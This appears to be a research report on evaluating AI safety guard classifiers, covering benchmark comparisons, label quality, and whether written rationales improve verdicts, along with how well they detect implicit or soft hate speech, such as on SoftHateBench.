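On ToxicChat, GuardReasoner was 94.9% accurate, compared with 92.2% for Llama Guard 3. Of the 5,083 prompts Zheng and colleagues used, GuardReasoner caught about 314 harmful ones and Llama Guard 3 about 179, with almost the same number of false alarms. By that dataset's labels, GuardReasoner was clearly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. On OpenAI Moderation, it caught about 77 more harmful prompts than Llama Guard 3 but raised about 245 more false alarms, which an operator would probably not accept.

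On ToxicChat, RSafe and ShieldGemma have the same accuracy, 95.7%, but RSafe's F1 is more than 10 points higher. RSafe caught about 113 more harmful prompts and also raised about 113 more false alarms.

GuardReasoner also appears to flag prompts more strictly than Llama Guard 3 in the *RealGuard* averages. Across the six prompt sets, its recall is 89.6%, compared with 63.4% for Llama Guard 3, but its accuracy is only 2 points higher (88.5% compared with 86.5%). On responses, its accuracy is more than 8 points higher, so more of the gain there probably comes from better distinguishing harmful responses from safe ones.

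Qwen3Guard, a label-only guard from Alibaba, shows how much strictness alone can change a score. It has a middle label for borderline content, which a tester can count as harmful (the strict reading) or harmless (the loose reading). *RealGuard* reports both, so the same model appears twice in these prompt scores:

| Guard | OpenAI Moderation | Aegis | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict | 68.41 | 91.58 | 68.54 |
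| GuardReasoner 8B | 72.15 | 90.58 | 78.55 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, loose | 81.24 | 76.19 | 82.67 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 79.11 | 71.93 | 54.03 |

Qwen3Guard scores 13 points higher on OpenAI Moderation and 15 points lower on Aegis under the loose reading than under the strict one. On these two sets, GuardReasoner's scores resemble Qwen3Guard's strict scores, and Llama Guard 3's resemble its loose ones. Much of the difference between GuardReasoner and Llama Guard 3 on these sets could therefore come from how strictly each guard defines harm. This explanation doesn't fit ToxicChat, where Llama Guard 3 scores far below Qwen3Guard under either reading.

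Qwen3Guard is a stronger baseline than Llama Guard 3 or ShieldGemma. With the loose reading, it averages 84.50 over the three tasks, slightly above GuardReasoner's 83.95 in the same tests. In GuardReasoner's own paper, the older WildGuard, a label-only guard with 7 billion parameters, averages 81.96, only 2.1 points behind GuardReasoner. Llama Guard 4 scores 65.5 on prompts and 64.4 on responses, no better than Llama Guard 3.

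### Why the label-only scores are so low, and so unstable

A guard with a narrow policy will score poorly on a test with a broad one, even if it applies its own policy perfectly. Suppose a share q of the harmful items in a test falls outside the guard's policy. Its recall can then be at most 1 − q, and even with no false alarms its F1 can't exceed

2(1 − q) / (2 − q).

A guard that applies its policy perfectly will score an F1 of only 75 if the policy excludes 40% of the harmful items. ShieldGemma's four categories leave out privacy and misinformation, two of WildGuardTest's four broad areas of harm, and it scores 57.74 on WildGuardTest's prompts. On OpenAI Moderation, whose categories are much closer to its own, it scores about 79 and beats GuardReasoner and RSafe. Rao and colleagues warn that guards built on other definitions of harm may do worse on WildGuardTest for this reason.

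The mismatch can also lower the score of a guard that defines harm broadly. A request for help with fraud doesn't fit any of OpenAI Moderation's eight categories, so flagging it may count as a false alarm even though the decision is sensible. Some of GuardReasoner's 245 extra false alarms could be of this kind. GuardReasoner doesn't take a policy as input, so a tester can't tell it to ignore fraud.

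ToxicChat has a related problem. *CourtGuard* (2026), a paper on adapting guards to new policies, audits disagreements with ToxicChat's labels. The dataset labels toxicity and jailbreaking separately, so testers who want a single safe/unsafe label have to merge them. The audit also found many borderline cases of erotica and harassment, on which policies differ. It attributes most of the disagreements to mismatched objectives and messy real-world data rather than isolated annotator mistakes. Llama Guard 3's low score on ToxicChat may therefore partly reflect a different policy, but the audit does not show how large that effect is.

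Wen and colleagues' scoring rule adds another obstacle. A guard gets credit for an unsafe item only if it also names the right category of harm, except for WildGuard, which doesn't output categories. For instance, a guard that flagged the reply about subway fares as theft would get no credit, because that reply is labeled violence and abetting in BeaverTails. ThinkGuard had been trained on these categories, while Llama Guard 3 came with a different list.

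Macro F1 probably makes this worse for Llama Guard 3, because it counts a rare category as much as a common one. *RealGuard* scores only safe/unsafe classification, and on BeaverTails it reports 86.29 for ThinkGuard and 67.66 for Llama Guard 3. That 18.6-point gap is still large, but well below the 27.0-point gap in macro F1.

The choice of test items can matter even more than the scoring. Liu and colleagues give Llama Guard 3 an F1 of 44.36 on a SafeRLHF sample of 2,000 items, while Zheng and colleagues give it 89.0 (reported as 0.890) on a different sample of 16,422. *RealGuard* also used 2,000 items and reports 44.85, so the low score is probably not due to a mistake in running the model. GuardReasoner scores 70.04 on the smaller sample and 91.7 on the larger one, so its lead over Llama Guard 3 shrinks from 25.7 points to 2.7.

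ShieldGemma has similar SafeRLHF scores in the GuardReasoner and RSafe papers (47.07 and 48.6), but its XSTest score is 73.86 in the first and 36.2 in the second. The XSTest samples also differ, with 446 and 1,800 responses, and the choice of threshold could affect ShieldGemma's scores too. With differences this large, subtracting a baseline's score in one paper from a reasoning guard's score in another would be meaningless.

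### The relabeling study

Liu and colleagues argue that GuardReasoner's scores understate its performance because some test labels are wrong. To check, they sampled items on which the 8-billion-parameter model disagreed with the label. Three annotators, all with a master's degree in science or engineering and expertise in language models, relabeled these items. They could see the model's prediction and explanation. The reported agreement rate was 93.8%, and the annotators settled the remaining cases by majority vote.

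With the new labels, GuardReasoner's F1 rose from 81.09 to 89.92 on prompts, from 81.22 to 86.98 on responses, and from 89.96 to 96.05 on refusals. Llama Guard 3's F1 on prompts rose only from 68.47 to 69.37, so GuardReasoner's lead on that task grew from 12.6 points to 20.6. On OpenAI Moderation, the new labels put GuardReasoner ahead, raising its F1 from 72.00 to 83.36 and lowering Llama Guard 3's from 79.69 to 77.66.

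But the design could raise GuardReasoner's score and not lower it. The annotators rechecked only the items it had got wrong, and with two possible labels, changing the label of a wrong answer makes it right. Suppose 40 labels in a test set are wrong and GuardReasoner agrees with 15 of them. The annotators could correct the other 25, each time in GuardReasoner's favor, but they would never find the 15 that inflate its score. A fair version would also recheck a random sample of the answers scored as correct, along with the other guards' errors.

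Showing annotators the explanation is also a problem, because a fluent explanation can make a wrong verdict sound reasonable. *RealGuard*, whose guard starts from GuardReasoner's weights, gives an example in which a user asks whether digoxin, a heart drug, is fatal, and the assistant says it isn't. The guard wrongly labels this answer harmless, and its explanation describes it as factual information with no negative implications. An overdose of digoxin can kill, but an annotator who didn't know this might well accept the explanation.

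Some of the label corrections are probably right. Under the new labels, GPT-4o, prompted to reason step by step, rose from 78.00 to 81.28 on prompts, and Llama Guard 3 improved slightly overall. If the annotators had just adopted GuardReasoner's answers, the other models' scores would more likely have fallen. GPT-4o's gain is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because GPT-4o wrote the explanations GuardReasoner was trained on, and the two may classify borderline cases similarly.

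Labels for borderline content are uncertain. Three annotators labeled each WildGuardTest item, and their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.55 on harmful prompts and 0.50 on harmful responses. It was 0.72 on refusals, which are easier to recognize. Harm that a reader has to infer is likely to be among the disputed items, so label errors could affect those cases more than the average.

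Liu and colleagues present the study mainly as evidence that the explanations help people find bad labels, and they acknowledge that agreement with a model is only a crude measure of how good its explanations are. The original scores are safer for comparing guards.

### No separate score for implicit harm

None of the three papers reports a separate score for implicit hate, coded language or dual-use requests. GuardReasoner reports its results by task and test set. Wen and colleagues include the separate harm categories in their macro F1 but report only the average. RSafe did not train on WildGuardTest, and under its default policy it ties with Llama Guard 3 there overall. Zheng and colleagues separate plain prompts from jailbreaks on this test set, but a jailbreak hides a request inside a story or a role, and the request itself may be quite explicit.

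Some of the test sets probably contain implicit harm. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 write requests about stereotypes, on topics such as body shaming and discrimination against immigrants. But a request for a hostile joke about immigrants usually names its target and purpose, unlike a post that leaves the reader to infer the hostile conclusion. XSTest tests whether guards wrongly flag harmless prompts that contain alarming words, so a good score there doesn't show that a guard can detect implied harm.

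ToxicChat is the most promising of these sets, since its labels cover indirect intent and GuardReasoner's gain there doesn't come from extra false alarms. But only about 7% of the full dataset is toxic, and some of that is jailbreaks or erotica. The roughly 135 more harmful prompts that GuardReasoner caught in Zheng and colleagues' test could be sexual role-play that Llama Guard 3 allows, or veiled insults. The dataset and both models are public, so a researcher could sort those prompts by hand to find out.

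## Does the written reasoning cause the gains?

On the standard test sets, guards that write out their reasoning before the verdict do at best slightly better than well-trained guards that learned from labels alone. The scores in the previous section can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the reasoning guards also differed from Llama Guard and ShieldGemma in their training data, and often in their base model. Training the same base model twice on the same examples, once with rationales and once with only the labels, removes those differences. Five papers report comparisons close to this. Their results conflict, but a weak label-only baseline probably explains the largest gap in favor of reasoning.

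### Two experiments on one training set

Liu and colleagues compared training on labels alone with training on GPT-4o's rationales, using GuardReasoner's training data and Llama 3.2 1B as the base model. They report an average F1 of 74.71 for labels alone and 81.01 for rationales. The 74.71 looks like an error, because the three task scores behind it average 72.28. With that correction, the gap would be 8.7 points, a strong result for reasoning.

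In June 2026, Na repeated the experiment with the same base model on the same corpus and found no gap. The version trained on labels alone scored 81.42, and the version trained on rationales scored 81.35. Na trained each version three times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation was at most 0.4, so the 0.07 difference is noise.

| Base model | Experiment | With rationales | Labels only |
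|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GuardReasoner ablation | 81.01 | 72.28 (printed as 74.71) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Na's repeat | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base (220 million parameters) | Na's repeat | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large (395 million) | LeanGuard | – | 82.90 |

The two studies nearly agree about the Llama model trained on rationales. They disagree by 9 points about how well it does without them.

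Rationales lowered the score of T5-base, an older and smaller model, by 7 points. Na suspects exposure bias. In training, the model always continues a well-written rationale, but at run time it has to continue its own, mistakes included. A model this small probably writes poor rationales, so the result is weak evidence about larger guards, and Na treats it only as supporting evidence.

LeanGuard, the label-only guard that Na built from ModernBERT-large, has the highest score in the table. ModernBERT is an encoder, so it reads the whole text in both directions at once and doesn't generate any. Three small classifiers on top of it give the verdicts on prompts, responses and refusals. LeanGuard beat the released GuardReasoner models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, which scored 82.05 and 82.50. These models were built from different base models, and ModernBERT's pretraining is newer,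 so Na claims only that a small classifier is good enough without reasoning.

The released 1B GuardReasoner leads Na's label-only Llama model by 0.63 points. Even this small lead may have nothing to do with rationales, because GuardReasoner had a second stage of training on borderline examples and the label-only model did not.

### Why the first label-only baseline was so weak

The label-only scores in GuardReasoner's ablation vary erratically, in ways that a lack of reasoning can't easily explain. In each cell below, the first number is for labels alone and the second is for rationales, before the second training stage.

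| Model size | Prompts | Responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 70.74 → 78.57 | 77.99 → 78.46 | 68.10 → 85.99 | 72.28 → 81.01 |
| 3B | 78.05 → 80.00 | 66.78 → 79.30 | 73.38 → 86.51 | 72.74 → 81.94 |
| 8B | 66.13 → 80.35 | 79.75 → 80.03 | 56.57 → 89.64 | 67.48 → 83.34 |

On responses, rationales appear to add 12.5 points at 3B but less than half a point at 1B and 8B. On prompts, they appear to add 2 points at 3B, 8 at 1B and 14 at 8B. A real benefit from reasoning should vary less than this. The label-only average also drops by 5 points between 3B and 8B, although a larger model would normally do better.

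About two-thirds of the gap at 1B comes from refusals. Liu and colleagues also trained label-only models on WildGuardTrain alone, and these scored about 88 on refusals at every size. Adding the other three datasets cut that score by 15 to 31 points. Those datasets mainly have labels for harm, so their refusal labels may have been missing or unreliable when the baseline was trained on them. Na used the finished GuardReasoner corpus, in which every example has all three labels, and this would explain why Na's label-only model avoided the problem. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues describe the baseline's data only as a mix of the source datasets.

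Overfitting could also have contributed. GuardReasoner's first stage made three passes through the data, while Na's models made one. If the baseline was also trained on every label three times, it may have memorized some of the wrong ones, and the 8B model would have memorized them most easily. But LeanGuard improved slightly, to 83.37, on a longer training schedule, and the models trained on WildGuardTrain alone show no collapse on refusals.

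The label-only WildGuard scores 14.5 points above the 8B baseline on the same tests, so better label-only training was clearly possible. GuardReasoner's ablation is therefore poor evidence that the rationales caused its gains, and Na's repeat deserves more weight.

Na's result is narrower than the paper's conclusion suggests. The conclusion extends the finding to models with 3 billion parameters, but the evidence at that size compares GuardReasoner 3B with LeanGuard, a different kind of model. GuardReasoner 8B still scores higher than LeanGuard, with 84.09 in its own paper. A model with 1 billion parameters may be too small to reason well.

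### Rationales can help as training material

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) of Nvidia tested a larger model. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the WildGuard data, once with labels alone and once with rationales from DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 was given the correct labels when it wrote the rationales, as GPT-4o was for GuardReasoner. After checking 100 rationales by hand, the team filtered out repetitive or rambling text and any mention of the given label.

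They also trained a dual-mode guard. Half of its examples included a rationale and half had only a label, with a marker at the start of the prompt to show which kind of answer to give. An operator can therefore switch the reasoning on or off without changing the model. The F1 scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, were:

| Version of the 8B guard | Standard safety tests | DynaGuardrail | CoSA |
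|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 83.2 | 87.1 | 81.8 |
| Full rationales | 84.1 | 87.6 | 88.2 |
| One-sentence rationales | 84.1 | 87.6 | 83.7 |
| Dual mode, reasoning off | 84.7 | 87.7 | 83.2 |
| Dual mode, reasoning on | 84.6 | 87.0 | 86.5 |

On the standard tests, full rationales add 0.9 points. The dual-mode guard scores slightly higher, and it scores just as well with its reasoning off. It writes no rationale in that mode, so any gain over the label-only model came from training.

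On CoSA, by contrast, the dual-mode guard scores 3.3 points higher with its reasoning on. CoSA tests policies that may contradict what the guard learned, for instance by allowing slurs in a game or graphic descriptions in a film or legal setting. The guard uses the same weights in both modes, so the written rationale must account for the difference. This is the clearest evidence in any of these papers that writing a rationale can improve a verdict. The result comes from one training run, but the score with reasoning on had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points across four rounds of sampling.

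DynaGuardrail also includes custom policies, such as bans on financial or tax advice, but reasoning makes almost no difference on them. Sreedhar and colleagues attribute this to overlap with the categories the guard had already learned. That seems plausible, because reasoning should help less when training has already covered the rule.

ThinkGuard's results point the same way as the dual-mode guard's, because ThinkGuard gives its verdict before its explanation. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 on the BeaverTails examples with and without the critiques:

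| Test set | F1, labels only | F1, with critiques | AUPRC, labels only | AUPRC, with critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 83.7 | 82.3 | 91.0 | 91.2 |
| ToxicChat | 56.0 | 63.5 | 59.1 | 65.3 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.6 | 75.4 | 80.9 | 79.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 73.8 | 78.7 | 76.2 | 80.5 |
| Reported average | 72.3 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 79.1 |

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarizes precision across every threshold, so a guard can't raise it just by flagging more messages. The gains of 6 points on ToxicChat and 4 on WildGuardMix, both new to ThinkGuard, therefore suggest that training on critiques helped it rank harmful messages above harmless ones more reliably. On BeaverTails, which supplied the training examples, the critiques lowered F1 slightly. A label-only model may do well on familiar data by learning its quirks, and having to explain each label may push the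 model toward features that also work on other data. That would help with unfamiliar kinds of harm, although the comparison doesn't show which messages ThinkGuard got right.

ThinkGuard did worse when Wen and colleagues trained it to write its explanation before the verdict. On BeaverTails, this version's macro F1 was 69.3, compared with 76.4 for the verdict-first version and 75.4 for training on labels alone. Ordinary F1 hardly differed between the two orders (81.7 and 82.3), so most of the loss was probably in the rarer harm categories. They report this test only for BeaverTails, where even the verdict-first explanations helped little, so we don't know how the reasoning-first version would have done on ToxicChat.

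### Do rationales save training data?

Sreedhar and colleagues argue that rationales let a guard learn from far fewer examples. With 5,000 random examples, their reasoning guard scored 84.2 on the standard tests, as good as with the full training set. With 500 examples, it scored 82.8, but only after 50 passes through the data. In a separate test with the usual number of passes, models trained on 500 examples averaged 74.6.

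These numbers show that a reasoning guard needs little data, but not that it needs less than a label-only guard. That would require comparing it with a label-only model trained on the same 5,000 examples, and their main results include only one trained on the full set. Na's results suggest that label-only guards can also do well with less data, since LeanGuard reached 81.43 with a quarter of its corpus. That is still about 32,000 examples, so it doesn't refute the claim for very small datasets. ThinkGuard's experiments varied the amount of training data both with and without critiques. The critiques gave only a slight lead at 3,000 and 6,000 examples, and the lead grew beyond 9,000. If rationales mattered most when data is scarce, one would expect the lead to shrink as data increased.

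### RSafe's unexplained ablation

Na tested models that imitate written rationales, so the result may not carry over to RSafe, which learns by reinforcement from its own attempts. Zheng and colleagues report scores for RSafe without reinforcement learning and without reasoning. On the 0 to 100 scale, F1 was:

| Test set | Without reinforcement learning | Without reasoning | Full RSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
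| ToxicChat | 66.8 | 65.2 | 72.8 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 75.8 | 78.0 | 76.4 |
| Aegis | 81.9 | 81.5 | 84.9 |
| SafeRLHF responses | 84.0 | 84.6 | 92.1 |
| BeaverTails responses | 71.7 | 72.0 | 83.2 |
| XSTest responses | 37.4 | 47.4 | 81.6 |

Full RSafe beats the version without reasoning on five of the six sets, and its average over all six is 10.4 points higher. More than half of that gain comes from XSTest. Under the earlier formula for F1 and accuracy, the XSTest scores imply that each version caught about 120 harmful responses, but full RSafe raised roughly 215 fewer false alarms. On ToxicChat, full RSafe caught about 45 more harmful prompts with almost the same number of false alarms.

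The paper never defines the version without reasoning, so it is unclear how much of this is due to reasoning. The most natural reading is that it was Qwen2.5 trained with reinforcement learning to answer with only a label, since Zheng and colleagues cite the ablation as evidence that reasoning and reinforcement learning are both indispensable. It could also be Qwen2.5 after ordinary fine-tuning on labels, or a model with no further training that answers immediately. Its scores are within 2.2 points of the version without reinforcement learning on every set except XSTest, so whatever training it had seems to have had little effect.

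Even on the natural reading, the comparison would be unfair to label-only guards. RSafe can learn from a message only if its four attempts differ. A model that outputs one word will often give the same word all four times, while writing a rationale gives a model more ways to reach a different answer. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this problem, because it shows the model the correct label every time. A fairer control would fine-tune Qwen2.5 on the labels of the same 10,000 examples, but no version in the ablation is described that way.

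Sreedhar and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, using the same algorithm as RSafe on examples their guard found difficult. Some scores rose, but the overall score fell. They had already fine-tuned their guard on rationales from a much stronger model, which may have left less for reinforcement learning to improve. RSafe's ablation is consistent with a benefit from reasoning, but it can't establish one until someone identifies the missing variant.

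### Does the rationale change the verdict?

If rationales don't improve accuracy, the guard's verdict may already be fixed when it starts writing. Na bounds how much a rationale could help in that case. Suppose the guard has an initial verdict on each message, and its final verdict matches the initial one with probability at least 1 − ε. The rationale can then correct a wrong initial verdict on at most a share ε of messages.

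To estimate ε, Na sampled several rationales for each input and took a majority vote. The verdict changed on 5.08% of inputs. Na concludes that the rationale mostly justifies a decision the model has already made.

The measurement doesn't quite match the bound. Every vote in the majority came after a rationale, so even a unanimous vote doesn't show what the guard would have decided without one. To measure ε directly, Na would have to make the guard answer immediately and compare that verdict with the one it gives after a rationale, as an operator can with Nvidia's dual-mode guard.

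A 5% change in verdicts is also large enough to matter. In the *RealGuard* tests, the 8B GuardReasoner got about 11% of prompts wrong, so correcting 5% of verdicts would remove a large part of such errors. The changes may also be concentrated in borderline messages. If implicit harm made up a tenth of a test set and all the changes fell there, resampling would change half of the verdicts on implicit harm while the overall rate stayed at 5%.

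Na also trained a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's internal state) to read the verdict at the end of the rationale, then applied it near the beginning. The average confidence in "harmful" was about 0.67 at both points. This is better evidence that the verdict forms early, but an average can stay flat while confidence for individual messages rises and falls.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) repeats the resampling test on a guard that also accepts images. New rationales changed 2.5% of verdicts on text and 7.8% on images. Verdicts with longer rationales were no more accurate than those with shorter ones. This finding about length is weak evidence against reasoning, because a guard may write more when a case is hard, which would hide any benefit from the extra text.

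The paper, from July 2026, introduces ResponseGuard, a label-only guard with 2 billion parameters. Na trained it on the corpus behind GuardReasoner-VL, a 3-billion-parameter reasoning guard for text and images, but discarded the rationales. ResponseGuard's average F1 on text responses was 79.7, compared with 78.8 for GuardReasoner-VL. It scored higher on only two of the five text sets, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails, but these are the largest, so they dominate the average. On text prompts, Na's two 2B label-only guards came within a point of GuardReasoner-VL. With images included, the reasoning guard led 78.7 to 75.9 on prompts.

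The guards again have different base models. Na attributes the gap on images to weak perception rather than missing reasoning, since GuardReasoner-VL places almost no attention on the image when it gives its verdict. But Na suggests that a rationale could help interpret subtle intent, and that this matters more for prompts than for responses. A harmful response usually contains the harmful material, while a prompt may only hint at what the user wants.

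### Recall under a strict limit on false alarms

Reasoning can also make a guard harder to run at a low false-positive rate. Na compared LeanGuard with a reasoning guard when each could flag only 1% of harmless items. LeanGuard caught 44.8% of the harmful items and the reasoning guard caught 10.1%.

The reasoning guard's score was the probability it gave to the word "harmful" after writing its rationale, and such scores are mostly close to 0 or 1. Suppose 3% of harmless messages score practically 1. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of harmless messages has to set the threshold above most of those scores, and then also misses most of the harmful messages the guard had correctly flagged, because their scores are just as close to 1.

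This could be a serious problem for implicit harm, where an operator would want the guard to separate a probable dog whistle from a merely possible one. However, the experiment compares an encoder with a text generator, so their different architectures may account for some of the gap. A label-only Llama model would have been a better control. LeanGuard also missed more than half of the harmful items at this limit.

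### What the rationale costs

The 8B GuardReasoner writes about 15 times as many tokens as its label-only version but takes only 2.6 times as long. Liu and colleagues measured 35.8 milliseconds per query for GuardReasoner and 13.9 for the label-only version on one Nvidia H100 chip. Sreedhar and colleagues found a similar ratio for full rationales, which added 171% to their guard's average time of 0.019 seconds per item. One-sentence rationales added 35%.

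Na estimates that GuardReasoner uses about 100 times as much computation as a label-only model a third of its size. This estimate counts each new token as a full pass through the network, but in practice models store intermediate results, so each new token takes much less computation. Na's later paper gives a figure of about 150 times, which compares the time for one verdict on a single graphics card, again with a smaller label-only model.

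GuardReasoner's 35.8 milliseconds per query must be an average over many queries processed together. An 8B model stored at 16 bits per weight takes up about 16 gigabytes, which an H100 needs roughly 5 milliseconds to read from memory. It normally has to read all the weights for every token, so a single query with a 260-token rationale would take over a second. Batching lets many queries share each read, which lowers the operator's costs, but each user still waits for the whole rationale.

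The wait matters most when a guard checks a response as the chatbot writes it. ResponseGuard can run after each sentence and stop a harmful answer partway through, but a reasoning guard would have to write a new rationale each time. A prompt needs only one check, so a one-sentence rationale may be fast enough for most services. But the short rationales lost most of the advantage on CoSA, the one test where reasoning clearly helped.

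### The tests may be too easy to reward reasoning

Na concedes that the lack of a gain may be due to the benchmarks. A single linear direction in LeanGuard's internal representation separates harmful from harmless items with an AUC of 0.926, meaning it ranks a random harmful item above a random harmless one about 93% of the time. LeanGuard also matched the 1B GuardReasoner when limited to 512 tokens per item. Most of these items can evidently be classified without several steps of inference or the context of a long conversation, so a rationale has little to add.

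The same-base results show that a guard can recognize an ordinary harmful request without writing out its reasoning. They are weaker evidence about the implicit and coded harm this report covers, because none of the test sets in these comparisons is devoted to soft hate or coded language.

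## Do reasoning models detect implicit hate better?

The published tests don't show that reasoning models generally detect implicit hate better than models that answer directly. On the subtlest posts in SoftHateBench, the benchmark from Su and colleagues, one reasoning model caught no more than ShieldGemma, while another had the highest score. BiasGuard, a guard model that reasons about prejudice before giving a verdict, beat Llama Guard and ShieldGemma by wide margins, but an ordinary chat model given written rules came close. Su and colleagues did not test GuardReasoner, ThinkGuard or RSafe, so it is unknown how well they detect soft hate.

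Some posts labeled "implicit" are much harder to detect than others. *ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) separates posts that say something hostile in plain words, but without a slur, from posts that state one thing and imply another. "Gay people have no place in this country" belongs to the first group, and a classifier can recognize it without much inference. Reasoning should help mainly when a post leaves the hostile part unstated, which is what SoftHateBench is meant to test.

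### How SoftHateBench hides a hostile conclusion

To build the benchmark, Su and colleagues collected 265,959 real posts and comments from six public datasets, removed duplicates and harmless items, and kept only the 16,426 that more than seven of eleven detectors flagged. For each one, the language model DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote down the hostile standpoint and the group it targeted.

The same model then worked backward from the standpoint, using a common pattern of argument to write a premise about the group that would justify the hostile conclusion. It split that premise into a shared value and a factual-sounding claim, which together make up the finished text.

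To find persuasive versions, Su and colleagues scored each step of the argument:

r = log[(effect + ε) / (cost + ε)],

effect = p_support × (1 − p_contradiction).

The two probabilities come from a model that judges whether one statement follows from another. Cost is higher when the step is surprising or poorly supported. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If the probability of support is 0.8, the probability of contradiction is 0.1 and the cost is 0.36, the effect is 0.72 and the score is log 2, or about 0.69. A search kept the best-scoring chains, and two hate-speech classifiers screened out candidates that still looked openly hateful.

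One of the source comments is about setting fire to a Muslim woman's headscarf. In the basic soft version, the writer says that public institutions often ban clothing that seems to promote a religious ideology, and that schools and governments in secular states have rejected Muslim women's headscarves. A second version replaces "Muslim women" with "women of that faith". In the subtlest version, written like a social-media post, the writer claims to have nothing against anyone's beliefs but finds it "telling" that certain religious garments keep getting banned.

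Each of these three tiers has 4,745 items, and a fourth set contains the 4,745 original hostile posts. The items cover 28 target groups, with at most 300 per group.

Some readers would take the basic headscarf text as a dry statement about secular law. Su and colleagues had three annotators check 500 items from each tier. The majority accepted 85% of the basic items as valid soft hate, 76% of those with a vague target group and 64% of the subtlest. Annotators could identify the target group in only 68% of the subtlest items. In a separate test, annotators correctly told generated posts from real soft hate on X 57% of the time, barely better than guessing, so the style of the generated posts is realistic.

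### Reasoning models at both ends of the table

The main results give each model's recall on the four sets, in percent:

| Model | Openly hostile | Basic soft hate | Vague group | Subtlest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 91.6 | 70.4 | 49.4 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 4B | 57.9 | 27.7 | 70.8 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.4 | 73.5 | 56.8 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 94.8 | 64.6 | 40.8 | 30.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83.0 | 35.7 | 18.4 | 24.6 |
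| Qwen3 4B | 93.5 | 72.8 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 78.7 | 48.9 | 28.6 | 10.7 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 82.2 | 61.1 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 71.2 | 16.5 | 5.2 | 0.6 |

GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that often reasons before it gives a label, caught 10.7% of the subtlest posts. ShieldGemma caught the same share, and the much smaller Gemma 3 caught about four times as many. Su and colleagues conclude that generic step-by-step reasoning isn't enough to detect soft hate. That seems right, but the result doesn't show that reasoning makes detection worse. GPT-5 mini, which OpenAI also designed to reason before answering, did best on the subtlest posts. These models differ in size, training and safety policy, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

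Invalid items can't explain GPT-OSS's low score. Even if every item it flagged was among the 64% that annotators accepted as valid, it caught only about 17% of those valid items.

The size of the drop from open to soft hate is harder to interpret, because the way the benchmark was built exaggerates it. The openly hostile posts had to be flagged by a vote that included Llama Guard, ShieldGemma, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3Guard, so they are unusually easy to detect, while the soft posts had to go undetected by two classifiers. The versions of Llama Guard and ShieldGemma tested here are also small, and larger ones might do better.

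Models may also miss some implicit hate because they don't count the target as a protected group, rather than because they fail to infer the meaning. GPT-OSS caught 55.3% of basic soft hate against gay and lesbian people but only 6.7% of that against "elites". The prompt covers "protected or identifiable groups", which could include elites, but many hate-speech policies wouldn't protect them.

### GPT-OSS rarely flags harmless posts either

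Recall alone can't show whether a model is bad at recognizing soft hate or just has a high threshold for flagging it. Su and colleagues omit harmless posts from their main results but include some in an appendix. They took 500 hostile standpoints, reversed them (from "should be restricted" to "should be protected", for example), and generated arguments for the reversed versions in the same way. They reported accuracy and macro F1, which here is the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless posts.

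If the test had equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, then

accuracy = (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2.

Many combinations of recall and false-positive rate give the same accuracy, but macro F1 narrows them down. GPT-OSS's accuracy of 55.1% and macro F1 of 44.1 imply a recall of about 11% and a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. GPT-5 mini's accuracy of 72.6% and macro F1 of 71.1 imply a recall of about 50% and a false-positive rate of about 5%. DeepSeek-V3.1's scores imply a recall of about 25% and almost no false positives. All three recalls match those for the subtlest tier in the main table, so the appendix probably used that tier.

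GPT-OSS therefore had plenty of room to flag more posts. Its low recall may come largely from a high threshold for calling a post hateful. Perhaps it checked for the threats, slurs and calls for exclusion listed in the prompt, and classified a post as safe when it found none. This is a guess, but a model that applies a policy literally would behave this way.

The harmless posts are also fairly easy to classify, because they argue in favor of the group. A harder test would include sincere policy arguments and true but unflattering facts, which a guard that searches for hidden premises might wrongly flag. GPT-5 mini may wrongly flag more than 5% of such posts.

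On Latent Hatred, a dataset of real tweets from ElSherief and colleagues, GPT-OSS was 76.6% accurate, DeepSeek-V3.1 76.3% and GPT-5 mini 81.1%. The gaps are much smaller on this dataset, but its annotators disagreed so often that nobody knows how accurate a model could reasonably be.

### What happens when someone supplies the premise

Su and colleagues gave three chat models the soft posts alone, then added the implied premise, and then also added the rule that leads to the hostile conclusion. On the subtlest tier, Qwen3 4B's recall rose from 23.0% to 92.4% with the premise and to 94.2% with both.

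Nearly all of the gain came from the premise, so the step that Qwen3 4B usually misses is probably the inference about the group.

But 92.4% is too high to measure how well the model understood the posts, because annotators accepted only 64% of these items as soft hate. If that share holds for the full tier, then out of every 100 posts, Qwen3 4B flagged at least 28 that the annotators would have rejected. It was probably reacting to the premise in those cases, since a statement like "this group harms our community" would look hostile next to almost any text. The experiment also included no harmless posts, so it can't show how often a supplied premise would cause a false alarm.

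A fairer test would have the model write the premise itself. The system in *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this. It first sorts posts by what the reader must supply to understand them. When a post refers indirectly to a group or event, a large language model explains the reference, and a small classifier uses that explanation to classify the post. The instructions don't push the large model toward either verdict. One example post calls the Atlantic "a big cup of bubble tea", which may allude to enslaved people thrown overboard.

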